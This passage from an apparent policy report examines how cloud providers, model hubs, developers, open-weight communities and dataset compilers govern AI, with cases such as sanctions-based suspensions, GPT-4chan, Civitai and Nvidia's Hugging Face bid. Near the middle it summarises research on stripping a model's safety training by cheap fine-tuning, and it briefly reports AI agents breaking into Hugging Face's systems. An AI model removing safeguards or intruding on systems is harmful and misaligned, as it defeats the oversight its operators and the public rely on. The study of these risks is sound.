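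The account was disabled because of the American sanctions, whoever disabled it. The US president could lift the sanctions and an American court could block them, but the Netherlands, where the ICC sits, could do neither. Heise also reports that Microsoft later hoped to avoid the problem because its lawyers had concluded that it only supplies a technical platform and that customers must decide which of their staff get accounts. Under that reading, the ICC would have made the decision about Khan, but the American government would also have to accept the reading.

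The second customer was Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49% owned by the Russian company Rosneft. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara, and Microsoft suspended the refiner's email and other services. Nayara complained that it could not reach its own data, although it had paid for its licences in full. It accused Microsoft of acting on its "unilateral interpretation" of EU sanctions when neither American nor Indian law required the suspension.

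Nayara had bought the services from Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, which was within reach of Indian courts. WorldECR (2025) reports that Nayara petitioned the Delhi High Court under India's arbitration law, claiming breach of contract. The court issued notice on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing. Microsoft said it was committed to its customers in India and was in talks with the EU about continuing service. According to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* (2025), the court recorded that the immediate problem had been solved and allowed Nayara to return to court if it happened again.

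Nayara called this a ruling in its favour, but the court never decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the services. The timing suggests that the lawsuit still worked. Unlike the regulator in D, India had a local Microsoft subsidiary to sue and a market that Microsoft would not want to lose. Nayara was also hard to ignore because it has about 8% of India's refining capacity.

In the third case, no government had told Microsoft to act. In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, largely in the Netherlands. Microsoft employees and outside campaigners were already protesting against the company's work for the Israeli military. Microsoft ordered a review, and in September Smith announced that it had disabled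 some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

Microsoft enforced its own rule, but only after journalists and protesters had put pressure on it. No sanctions were involved, so no government could restore the service by lifting them. The ministry could have claimed breach of contract, but a court would have had to decide whether Microsoft's terms allowed the suspension. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. If so, Microsoft's decision affected where the unit stored its recordings more than how it used them.

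### Do providers know what their customers run?

One objection to calling cloud companies governors is that they seldom look at what customers do with the machines. Milward told MPs that customers from around the world were "running what they want to run" in Microsoft's data centres. CoreWeave's witness described his company as a platform on which others build. Microsoft said that in the Israeli case it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. It apparently did not know what this large military customer was doing until journalists reported it.

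Cloud providers have good reasons not to inspect what their customers do. Hospitals and banks would not rent machines from a company that read their files, and a provider with millions of customers could not check them all by hand. Rules about use in the terms of service are therefore weak unless someone else discovers a breach, and a provider that never learns what a customer is doing does not meaningfully govern that customer's use of AI.

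But a provider can control who gets compute without knowing what they do with it. Khan and Nayara were on sanctions lists because of who they were, and Microsoft did not need to read their emails to know that. A chip maker can also sell to one company before another without knowing anything about their models. The objection therefore applies much less to allocation and suspension than to rules about use.

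Cloud providers could also monitor their customers more closely than they do. A company that hosts a model behind an API already handles every request. Smith said in June 2025 that Microsoft would track malicious use of its latest AI models and stop known attackers from using them. A provider that rents out machines sees less, but it still knows who pays, which chips they use and for how long. Using several thousand chips together for weeks suggests that a customer is training a large model, so some proposals would require providers to check customers who rent that much.

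## Platforms that distribute AI models

A model hub can open every public file its users upload, whereas a cloud company seldom looks at what its customers run. The best-known hub, Hugging Face, began in New York in 2016 as a chatbot start-up. At the time, developers posted models all over the internet, often in formats that other people's software could not read. Hugging Face gave them one place to store models for free and an open-source library, Transformers, to load them. It charges for extra features and for running models on its machines. Gorwa and Veale put the collection at over 300,000 models in August 2023. By September 2026 it had passed three million, according to The Indian Express (2026), and 18 million developers were using the site.

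### What a hub decides

A hub's operator first decides who may upload models. Hugging Face lets users publish a model without prior approval, whereas Kaggle, a Google-owned hub, required uploaders to apply through a form in 2023. Hugging Face's first terms of service, from May 2021, did little more than prohibit unlawful or misleading content and allow the company to remove anything it had concerns about.

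The hub also decides who may download files, often together with the uploader. Anyone can download most files on Hugging Face, but an uploader can require people to accept a contract and share their contact details first, as the Apertus team does. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, Hugging Face admitted only people whose email addresses were on a list the company supplied. Such a list works as long as nobody on it passes the file on. A form that anyone can fill in restricts access less, because Hugging Face did not verify the details, and Gorwa and Veale suggest it could be called "friction theatre".

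Someone looking for a translation model among three million will probably choose from the first few results, so the order of the results also matters. Hugging Face displays "trending" models, and Civitai, a hub for image-generating models, shows large sample pictures beside each one. Hugging Face's rules also allow it to make a model harder to find. It doesn't routinely disclose when it does this, so outsiders cannot tell how often it happens.

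A hub can offer tools that make a model easy to use, such as a box on the web page where visitors can try it, or a button that installs it on a server rented from Amazon or Microsoft. Removing these tools keeps out casual users but does little to stop anyone with some technical skill.

### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

Hugging Face considered nearly all of these options in 2022 before it blocked GPT-4chan. Kilcher had made the model by training GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, on 4chan posts. Viewers of his video about it could download the model with one click or try it on its Hugging Face page. A graduate student prompted it four times with harmless tweets. One reply was a single racial slur, and the reply to a sentence about climate change was a conspiracy theory about Jews.

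Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote on the model's page that the experiment was "pretty bad and inappropriate". As a compromise, he proposed disabling the text box and the one-click installation. Some critics wanted the model removed, while others thought it could help researchers detect hate speech. The staff looked for a way to give only researchers access, but could not find a licence or an access check that would ensure people used the model only for research.

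A moderator can judge a post by reading it, but a model file contains only numbers, and what it can produce appears only when someone runs it with the right prompt. Some of that output may be unlawful in itself. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and researchers found that GPT-J could reproduce at least 1% of its own. Models can also combine what they have learned into something new, such as a profile of a private person or a recording of a real person's voice saying words they never said. A hub may not discover any of this until people are already using the model. The law can also treat the model itself like the content it produces. British law on child abuse images, for example, covers data that someone could convert into such an image.

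A hateful post does its damage when people read it, but a model is also a tool that can keep writing new posts, and the person running it decides what it writes. Gorwa and Veale describe three things a hub could consider: what the uploader intended, what people have done with the model, and what they might do with it. Intention is the easiest to check, since it is often in the title or description, but an uploader can write a more innocuous description. Evidence of misuse is more reliable but usually arrives after the harm. Judging a model by what people might do with it would rule out almost every capable general model, including GPT-J, because such models are easy to retrain, as Kilcher showed. GPT-4chan was in some ways an easy case, because its maker had announced his purpose in a video.

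Hugging Face wrote its first detailed content policy two months later. The policy set rules for comments and discussions, but for models it only asked users for their views. In June 2023 the company applied one set of rules to all content. Its staff would now weigh both intention and evidence of misuse by considering where a model came from, how its developers had handled it and how people had used it. Restricted content included malware, sexual material made without the consent of the people it shows, and anything that breaches a licence.

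### Who can get a model removed

The licence rule soon let outsiders get models removed. In 2023 Hugging Face took down a model that generated singing in an imitation of Xi Jinping's voice. The model used a voice-conversion program whose licence forbade political uses, and Hugging Face cited that clause. It first published a redacted takedown request, then disclosed after press reports that the rights holder had made it. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether Chinese officials had pressured anyone. Hugging Face also removed a similar model named after Winnie the Pooh, a character often used to mock Xi, without recording a request.

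GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, had received a comparable demand from China in 2021, based on Chinese law. Many of the voice models remained available in Europe, so GitHub apparently refused to remove them worldwide. A hub that acts on one country's law can block a model in that country alone, whereas a breach of licence is a reason to remove it everywhere. Users in Brazil, for example, could still get satire of Xi from GitHub but not from the other American company, for reasons unrelated to Brazilian law.

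A platform can remove something by mistake, and correcting the mistake takes money. In 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America demanded that GitHub take down *youtube-dl*, a program for saving online videos. GitHub complied, but after protests and legal advice it restored the program and set aside $1 million to help developers fight similar demands. Microsoft had bought GitHub two years earlier and could afford this. Civitai, by contrast, had fewer than ten employees when Gorwa and Veale studied it.

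Hubs also fail to remove content that their own rules forbid. In 2019, GitHub quickly deleted copies of DeepNude, a program that generated fake nude pictures of women from ordinary photographs, but several copies were on the site in the autumn of 2023. Hugging Face's public log of takedown requests from governments and companies had ten entries by November 2023, when it hosted hundreds of thousands of models. The log omits at least one removal, so it undercounts interventions, but the staff had clearly not examined most of the models individually. With ten times as many models in 2026, they are even less likely to do so without automated checks.

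### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai opened in late 2022 with almost no moderation. It had copied its terms of service from a standard hosting contract, and its staff told users that "none of us are lawyers". When an artist complained about a model that imitated his style, Civitai emailed him to announce a contest for the best imitation. By 2023 the site was getting 25 to 30 million visits a month by an outside estimate, more than Hugging Face, and many visitors came for pornography.

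Civitai tightened its rules in mid-2023, after users complained and while it was probably looking for investors. It banned sexual images of real people but continued to host models that could reproduce a real person's face. The news site 404 Media found that year that users could combine these with pornographic models. Human reviewers checked a model's pictures only if the uploader had labelled it as depicting a real person or a child, so uploaders could avoid this review by leaving off the label. Civitai also let users offer rewards for models of particular people. In April 2024 it launched private storage where users could keep models that the site later deleted.

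Gorwa and Veale predicted that opponents of sites that distribute AI models might target the sites' income, including their payments. Something close to this happened in May 2025, when the company that processed Civitai's card payments stopped serving it because of the sexual content on the site. Civitai kept legal pornography but banned all models and images of real people, clothed or not, and told users it had to do so to continue talks with new payment companies.

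Journalists and campaigners had pressed Civitai for two years and won rules that it barely enforced. The payment companies got a much broader ban within days. They had leverage because Civitai could replace a model or an uploader far more easily than its card payments. A United States law against non-consensual intimate images, enacted the same month, may also have contributed. But that law gave platforms a year to set up a removal process, and it covers images, not the models that make them. No regulator had ordered Civitai to remove the models.

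The outcome protected people whom the older rules had failed, but this kind of control is crude. A payment company has little reason to distinguish a fake nude from a harmless portrait of a politician, and an uploader whose portrait is removed has no contract with the company and nobody there to complain to. The removals also affected only Civitai's copies, and users had begun downloading celebrity models in 2023, when the site first started removing them.

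### Developers that distribute their own models

The developer of a closed model makes the decisions about its own product that a hub makes about the models it hosts, and can enforce them on every request. Its usage policy lists what customers may not do.

Developers also exclude customers because of where they are or who owns them. OpenAI does not offer its services in China or Russia, and in 2024 it began blocking requests that Chinese developers had been sending anyway. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore can therefore lose access even if Singapore's government has no objection. American policy on China influenced this rule, but Anthropic chose the ownership threshold itself.

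OpenAI made a narrower decision in August 2026, when it said it would end access for the programming tool Cursor from November. SpaceX, led by Elon Musk, had bought Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in shares. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI could not be sure SpaceX would keep to the terms of its contract. OpenAI acted because of what the new owner might do, not because of Cursor's millions of lines of customers' code.

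How much a ban by one developer hurts a customer depends on the alternatives. Cursor can still offer Composer 2, which it built on Moonshot's open weights, and OpenAI cannot switch it off. Companies in China that Anthropic and OpenAI exclude can also use models published by Moonshot and others, which cost less than the strongest American models and have narrowed the gap with them. A ban by one developer therefore removes a good supplier but rarely ends a project. Bans would have more effect if the leading developers all excluded the same customers and nobody published comparable weights.

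### Nvidia's offer for Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. According to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's filing, shareholders would get $11.9 billion in cash and employees up to $1 billion in shares as an incentive to stay. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it.

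When Hugging Face raised money in 2023, its investors included Nvidia and three competing chip makers, Intel, AMD and Qualcomm. If Nvidia's purchase goes through, it will be the sole owner. Rival chip makers use Hugging Face to test models on their hardware and to reach developers, so they would depend on a competitor for both.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting models from every developer and chips from every maker, and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. Sceptics replied that Nvidia could keep this promise and still make models run fastest on its own hardware. This seems the most realistic risk. Hugging Face's staff maintain the Transformers library and decide which improvements to work on first. Unlike the volunteer in the earlier example, Nvidia would have a commercial reason to delay a competitor's request. AMD could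 maintain its own version because the library is open source, but it would have to persuade developers to use it.

Supporters of the deal say it would strengthen American open models against Chinese ones. Another argument in its favour is that Nvidia, which has uploaded more than 500 models to the hub, has an interest in a large supply of free models because people need chips to run them. That interest makes Nvidia unlikely to close the hub or charge everyone for downloads, but it gives much less protection to the makers of competing chips.

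Nvidia would also be more vulnerable to government pressure as an owner, because it needs the American government's permission to sell its best chips in China and has lobbied hard for looser restrictions. A government that wanted Hugging Face to remove certain Chinese models, for example, could put more pressure on Nvidia than on an independent hub. Nothing suggests that any government has tried this, though Nvidia warns investors in its filing that governments might restrict open models and so affect the platform.

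The US Justice Department wanted to know whether Nvidia's Hugging Face deal would let it "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and how Nvidia might use the hub against rivals, according to a Reuters report that cited two unnamed sources and that NDTV carried on 28 October. CNBC separately reported that the department had requested information from Nvidia, according to UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. In an older, ongoing investigation, officials have examined whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment. France also has an antitrust investigation into Nvidia, according to Stan (2026), *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

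The American review had produced no public decision by the end of November, when The Straits Times' *What are the various US federal and state probes faced by Nvidia* still listed it among the open investigations of Nvidia. The press had not reported any European review of the purchase. Huang had resigned and returned within weeks. While he was away, Delangue said that Hugging Face would continue to support open models whoever ran Nvidia, as Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) reports. But a promise in a chief executive's blog post may not hold after that executive leaves. Nvidia has since delayed its quarterly report to finish an internal investigation of other matters, according to RTTNews' *NVIDIA Delays Quarterly Filing Following Internal Review* (2026).

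### What competition law can and cannot do

US law prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Nvidia does not run a rival hub, so the Justice Department would need to argue that owning this one would help Nvidia weaken other chip makers, and that doing so would be profitable. The department can sue to block the purchase or accept conditions, such as a duty to give other chip makers the same technical access as Nvidia's own engineers. Such conditions would make Huang's assurances enforceable in court.

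Nvidia's lawyers would probably answer that developers could leave. Anyone can copy an open model to another site, and GitHub overtook the older SourceForge. The European Commission accepted a similar argument in 2018 when it approved Microsoft's purchase of GitHub without conditions. But a small disadvantage for rival chips might not make anyone leave. If the library supported Nvidia's new chips on the day of release and AMD's six weeks later, most users would not notice, and a regulator would struggle to tell whether favouritism or a shortage of staff caused the delay.

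If the sale goes through, the authorities can still act against a dominant company that uses its position to exclude rivals, but this takes much longer. The Justice Department's wider investigation of Nvidia began under President Biden and has not led to a case.

Competition law offers much less help to people who object to a hub's removals or a developer's refusal to serve a customer. In 2021 GitHub deleted a researcher's code that demonstrated flaws in Microsoft's email software. Security researchers routinely publish such code once a fix is available, and many suspected that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had influenced the decision. Even if it had, the deletion did not weaken any of Microsoft's competitors. American law also leaves companies largely free to choose their customers, with narrow exceptions for monopolists, so Cursor would struggle to force OpenAI to supply it while other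 developers sell comparable models.

Even if a competition authority kept Hugging Face independent of Nvidia, Hugging Face's staff would still decide alone which models to block, as they did with GPT-4chan. The regulator in D may also have a competition law to enforce, but neither company would give up the deal to satisfy a small market, so D will have to accept whatever US, and perhaps EU, authorities decide.

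## Open-weight models and their communities

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone who downloads them has a complete working model that neither the developer nor the hosting hub can take back. Any future owner of Hugging Face will therefore control only the copies on Hugging Face's servers.

### Why publication is hard to reverse

In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama models only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the weights on 4chan as a torrent. People who download a torrent also send pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central server for a court or company to shut down. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted copies, but the file kept circulating.

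When a developer publishes weights openly, anyone can copy them without a leak. Companies keep their own copies so that their products won't break if the original disappears. China blocks Hugging Face, so people there use mirrors, sites that copy its files, or ModelScope, a hub run by Alibaba. If an American court ordered Hugging Face to delete a Chinese model, ModelScope would still have it.

Many copies also differ from the original. Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits rather than 16. That would shrink the larger Apertus model from 132 gigabytes to about 33, small enough for the memory of an expensive laptop, though with some loss of quality. A hub can look for exact copies of a banned file by comparing fingerprints, short codes computed from a file's contents. A quantised or fine-tuned copy has a different fingerprint, so this search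 misses it. People can also share an adapter, a small file that contains only the changes to a model, which others apply to their own copy.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run quantised models on their own computers, where no cloud company can monitor them. The paper also describes how little it takes to remove a model's safety training. In a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning on ten deliberately harmful examples was enough and cost less than 20 cents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found in 2025 that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough.

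Qi and colleagues used fine-tuning to weaken the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model as well as an open one, so Gomes argues that restricting open weights doesn't address the real weakness, which is fine-tuning. But OpenAI runs customers' fine-tuning on its own machines, so it can inspect the examples, refuse the job or withdraw the feature. Meta can't do any of these things when someone fine-tunes a copy of Llama on their own computer.

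### Who still decides after release

The original developer decides whether to publish its next model. Meta had published the Llama models but offered Muse Spark only through an API in April 2026, and Alibaba also limited Qwen 3.6 Plus to an API. A developer can attach licence terms to its weights, though these are harder to enforce. It can correct a flaw in a new version but can't make users install that version, so the flaw remains in old copies and in models built from them.

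The maintainers of the software that runs models also have some control. Weights are useless without a program that does the model's calculations. When a developer changes a model's design, someone has to add support for it to programs such as llama.cpp, which many people use to run models at home, and maintainers can delay or refuse. They also choose the defaults. In early 2025, people who asked Ollama for "deepseek-r1" without specifying a size got a much smaller model, which DeepSeek had made by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's answers. Many believed they were running R1 itself. But the code is open, so if maintainers refuse to support a model, its developer can publish its own version of the program.

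People who upload derivatives of a model decide what to change and how to describe the changes. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects the Chinese government censors. DeepSeek had no grounds to object, because it had released R1 under a licence that permits almost any use. Perplexity likewise has no control over what others make from its version. A hub can remove a derivative from its site, but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

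### Italy's order against DeepSeek

DeepSeek published R1's weights on 20 January 2025 and also offered the model free through an app and a website. On 28 January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, gave the two Chinese companies behind the service 20 days to say what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. On 29 January the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

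The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called this answer completely insufficient. On 30 January it ordered them to immediately stop processing the data of users in Italy, and it opened an investigation.

New users could no longer download the DeepSeek app from the official stores, but according to press reports it still worked for people who had already installed it, and the website still opened. The Garante had a stronger position in 2023, when it issued a similar order against ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored access about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check. OpenAI wanted European customers, whereas DeepSeek gave its app away and probably had little Italian income to lose.

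The order did not affect the weights, because it covered only the personal data the two companies processed. People in Rome could still download R1 from Hugging Face. Microsoft added the model to its cloud on 29 January, the day DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores. An Italian company could therefore rent R1 from Microsoft or run it on its own servers without sending its users' questions to DeepSeek.

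The order could still serve its purpose, because the Garante was worried about what DeepSeek did with Italians' data, and that problem doesn't arise when someone else runs the model. DeepSeek controlled its app as any developer controls a closed model, but it had no such control over R1 on Microsoft's machines. An Italian hospital that runs R1 itself is responsible for its patients' data, and the Garante can inspect and fine it.

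If Italy had wanted to stop people using R1 because of what it could write, such as malicious software, an order against DeepSeek's service would have been nearly useless. Italy would have needed rules for Italian companies that host or use the model, and these would not have covered someone running it at home. Data protection law may sometimes apply to the weights too. In December 2024, the EU's data protection authorities said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, since some of the data may be extractable. The Garante could use this against an organisation in Italy that runs such a model, but not against copies abroad.

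### How far open models trail closed ones

How much a state loses when it cannot restrict open models depends on how good they are. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April, scored 151.6, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4. The two scores' margins of error overlap, so the gap in months is only a rough estimate.

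AISI published its first comparison for hacking in July, testing GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On short, narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model from February. On long exercises in simulated networks, it matched one from the previous November. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, the US government's counterpart, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but called it "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

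The most recent estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October 2026, puts the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. This does not show that the gap has widened since July, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests. The true gap may also be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The essay cautions that this figure may be unreliable, because private testers often run open models through outside companies, which may run them badly.

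A state that restricts closed models can delay access to their capabilities for roughly as long as open models take to match them. In April 2026 Anthropic strictly limited access to its Mythos model because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. If open models continue to trail by about half a year, software makers have about six months to find and repair the weaknesses before anyone can download a comparable model. At first such a model may need rented or expensive machines, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware caught up with the frontier within a year.

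Even a model that trails the frontier can do harm. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, and the fix shows an attacker where the flaw is. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai, the model's developer, cannot withdraw it from people who have downloaded it, so Firefox's developers would have to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering the update.

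The same gap measures how much a country without its own developers would lose if foreign companies cut it off. D's firms would have to work with models about half a year behind the best, which is tolerable for many purposes.

### How communities govern themselves

The people who build and maintain open models have their own rules. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* compares their projects with the fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that the political economist Elinor Ostrom studied. Ostrom found communities that had managed such resources for centuries under rules they made themselves, although many economists had expected people to ruin a shared resource unless somebody privatised or policed it.

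She identified eight features that the lasting communities tended to have:

- clear boundaries around the resource and its users
- rules on use and contribution that suit local conditions
- a say in the rules for those who live under them
- monitors accountable to the users
- penalties that grow with the offence
- cheap ways to settle disputes
- outside recognition of the community's right to organise
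- for large systems, several levels of organisation

The paper's clearest example of a model built this way is BLOOM, which the international research group BigScience released in 2022. The group trained it on a French public supercomputer, wrote an ethical charter for the project and published the weights under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses. The paper rates BLOOM well on boundaries, shared decisions and monitoring. Software projects usually have less formal arrangements, in which a few maintainers accept or reject changes and contributors gain authority by doing useful work. Research on open-source software found that lasting projects tend to have clear governance, active maintenance and low barriers for new contributors.

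Published weights fit poorly with Ostrom's first feature, clear limits on who may use a shared resource. The fishing communities she studied knew who was allowed to fish, but Apertus has had over four million downloads, and most of the people who downloaded it never joined the project. The Apertus charter binds only those who work on the model.

The paper rates penalties, along with the governance of energy use, as the least developed part of the field, although this is its author's judgement and not a measurement. A project can reject a contributor's code or ban someone from its discussions. It has no similar penalty for a stranger who uses the model to defraud people, or for a large company that profits from a free library and contributes nothing to its upkeep.

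The paper also warns of "openwashing", in which companies call a model open while keeping the data and computing power needed to make another one. Users can change their own copies but have no say in the next version, so the developer still governs the project.

### Can a law address "the community"?

A law can impose a duty only on someone who can receive an order, hold money and appear in court. Hugging Face and two French public computing organisations set up BigScience, the unincorporated research project that developed BLOOM. The project's researchers worked for universities and companies around the world. A court could order Hugging Face to do something with BLOOM, but the BLOOM community has no address or bank account, and nobody is authorised to speak for it.

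A state can still regulate parts of a community. Many large projects have a foundation that holds the name, the money and the website, and the law can impose duties on that foundation. The EU did this for software security in its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which created the category of open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open software meant for commercial use. It must have a security policy, cooperate with regulators and report certain flaws. The act exempts stewards from fines, probably because many are small charities that a large fine would close.

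This works for tasks that an organisation can perform, such as answering security reports. It would not work for a duty to prevent all misuse of a model, because the foundation cannot see who runs it. If the duty were too heavy, the contributors could copy the code and continue under a new name. The state could also prosecute individual uploaders, but many use pseudonyms and live abroad. D's regulator could enforce duties on a foundation only if the foundation had staff or money in D.

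### Should states restrict open weights?

Gomes, a government adviser in Brazil, argues that restricting open-weight models without offering a good alternative makes the risks harder for regulators to see. Most countries cannot train strong models, so open weights are one of their few ways to get one they control. If a government closes that route, people will turn to informal channels, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or use providers outside Western rules.

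Gomes offers two main pieces of evidence. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and in a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their employer had forbidden. Both show that people evade restrictions, but neither concerns a restriction on weights. Gomes cites no case of a state restricting open models and then losing sight of users it had been able to see.

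A ban would also reduce regulators' visibility less than the argument implies. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home is already hidden from them. If a ban forces that person to use a torrent instead, the authorities lose little more than a download count. The argument is much stronger where companies use the models through large cloud providers. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* reports that OpenAI strategist Dean Ball similarly wrote that scaring the big American providers away from hosting Chinese models would "just drive startups to sketchier providers".

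Those who favour restriction argue that it can work only at the moment of publication. Their opponents point out that open models also help defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. The article also reports Clément Delangue's view that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated. He says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" and that attackers have the advantage because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A small hospital without Hugging Face's skilled security staff also could not use the model in the same way.

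In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues, cited in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, found little evidence that open weights add risk beyond what criminals can already do with search engines and closed models, at least for the most discussed kinds of misuse. This is weak reassurance about hacking now, because the finding predates the large jumps in hacking ability that AISI saw in closed models in April 2026 and GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox.

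Gomes accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially with extreme capabilities, but proposes building safeguards into chips instead of restricting model files. So the two sides disagree more about new models than about published ones, which neither expects to recall. A ban on publishing a new model would drive people underground only if another developer published something similar. If only one country has such a ban, developers elsewhere probably will, and the best open-weight models now come from China.

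### American and Chinese policy

The US government has not required developers to get permission before publishing weights. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary programme in which the government tests the strongest models before release. In August officials told American AI companies that the tests would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, adds that an exempt model may still face testing if its abilities later increase sharply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

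American officials worry more about Chinese open models, which are cheap and popular with American companies. In July the press reported that the administration was considering sanctions on Chinese developers, bans on specific models and liability for companies that host them. Z.ai has been on the Entity List, which bars American companies from exporting to listed foreign organisations without a licence, since January 2025. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026), by mid-October 2026 the administration had not added any developers to the list over claims that they had trained their models on the answers of American ones. In November officials were discussing a milder measure, which would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to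 disclose Chinese AI use* gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Qwen in its customer service. Airbnb says it uses few Chinese models and runs them only through American providers. Congress is considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

A compulsory American scheme could also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment, but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

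China's government has encouraged open release. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for support for open-source AI, and Chinese companies have gained users abroad by giving their models away. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer a service to the public in China and exempt developers that do not, so a company that only publishes weights largely avoids them. As in the Italian case, the Chinese government controls the service more closely than the weights.

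Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are all based in China, so the Chinese government could order them at short notice to keep their next models closed. Foreign users would keep the versions they already have, but those would gradually fall behind the closed models.

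## Training datasets

Developers such as Moonshot need text and images to train their models, and most start from datasets that others have compiled from the web. The choices of the people who compile a dataset can therefore affect many models.

### From the web to a dataset

Since 2008, Common Crawl, an American non-profit, has run a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. It gives the resulting archive away for free. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that refined versions of the archive supplied over 80% of the training text of GPT-3 and Llama. Large developers also run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, so Common Crawl matters most to universities and companies that can't afford one.

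Common Crawl's archive is full of duplicates and junk, so someone has to decide what to keep. To build the FineWeb-Edu dataset, Hugging Face had a language model rate the educational quality of half a million text snippets from 0 to 5. The company then trained a smaller model to imitate those ratings, ran it over hundreds of millions of snippets and kept those that scored at least 3. A few employees chose that threshold, and it affects every model trained on the dataset. Developers who dislike it can filter Common Crawl differently, but only if they have enough staff and computers.

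Universities help create many of the smaller datasets that developers use for fine-tuning. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers who audit training data, traced 1,858 of these datasets from 44 popular collections. It reported that academic organisations helped to create 69% of them and industry laboratories 21% (Mahari, Chen et al., *The Data Provenance Initiative*, 2023).

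### LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit that relies heavily on volunteers, released LAION-5B in March 2022. The dataset was a list of 5.85 billion web addresses of images, each with the caption from its web page, and did not include the images themselves. The volunteers had taken the addresses from Common Crawl and used CLIP, an OpenAI model, to discard images that didn't match their captions. There were too many images for people to review, so LAION added an automatic estimate of how likely each one was to be unsafe and left users to filter them. Stable Diffusion, the first very popular open-weight image generator, was trained on parts of the dataset.

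In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION's list included links to images of child sexual abuse. Viewing or keeping such images is a crime, so Thiel worked without looking at them. He picked entries that LAION had rated as probably unsafe and checked them with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. He also searched for images similar to the matches. He found 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. The true number was probably higher, because PhotoDNA recognises only known images and many of the links were already dead.

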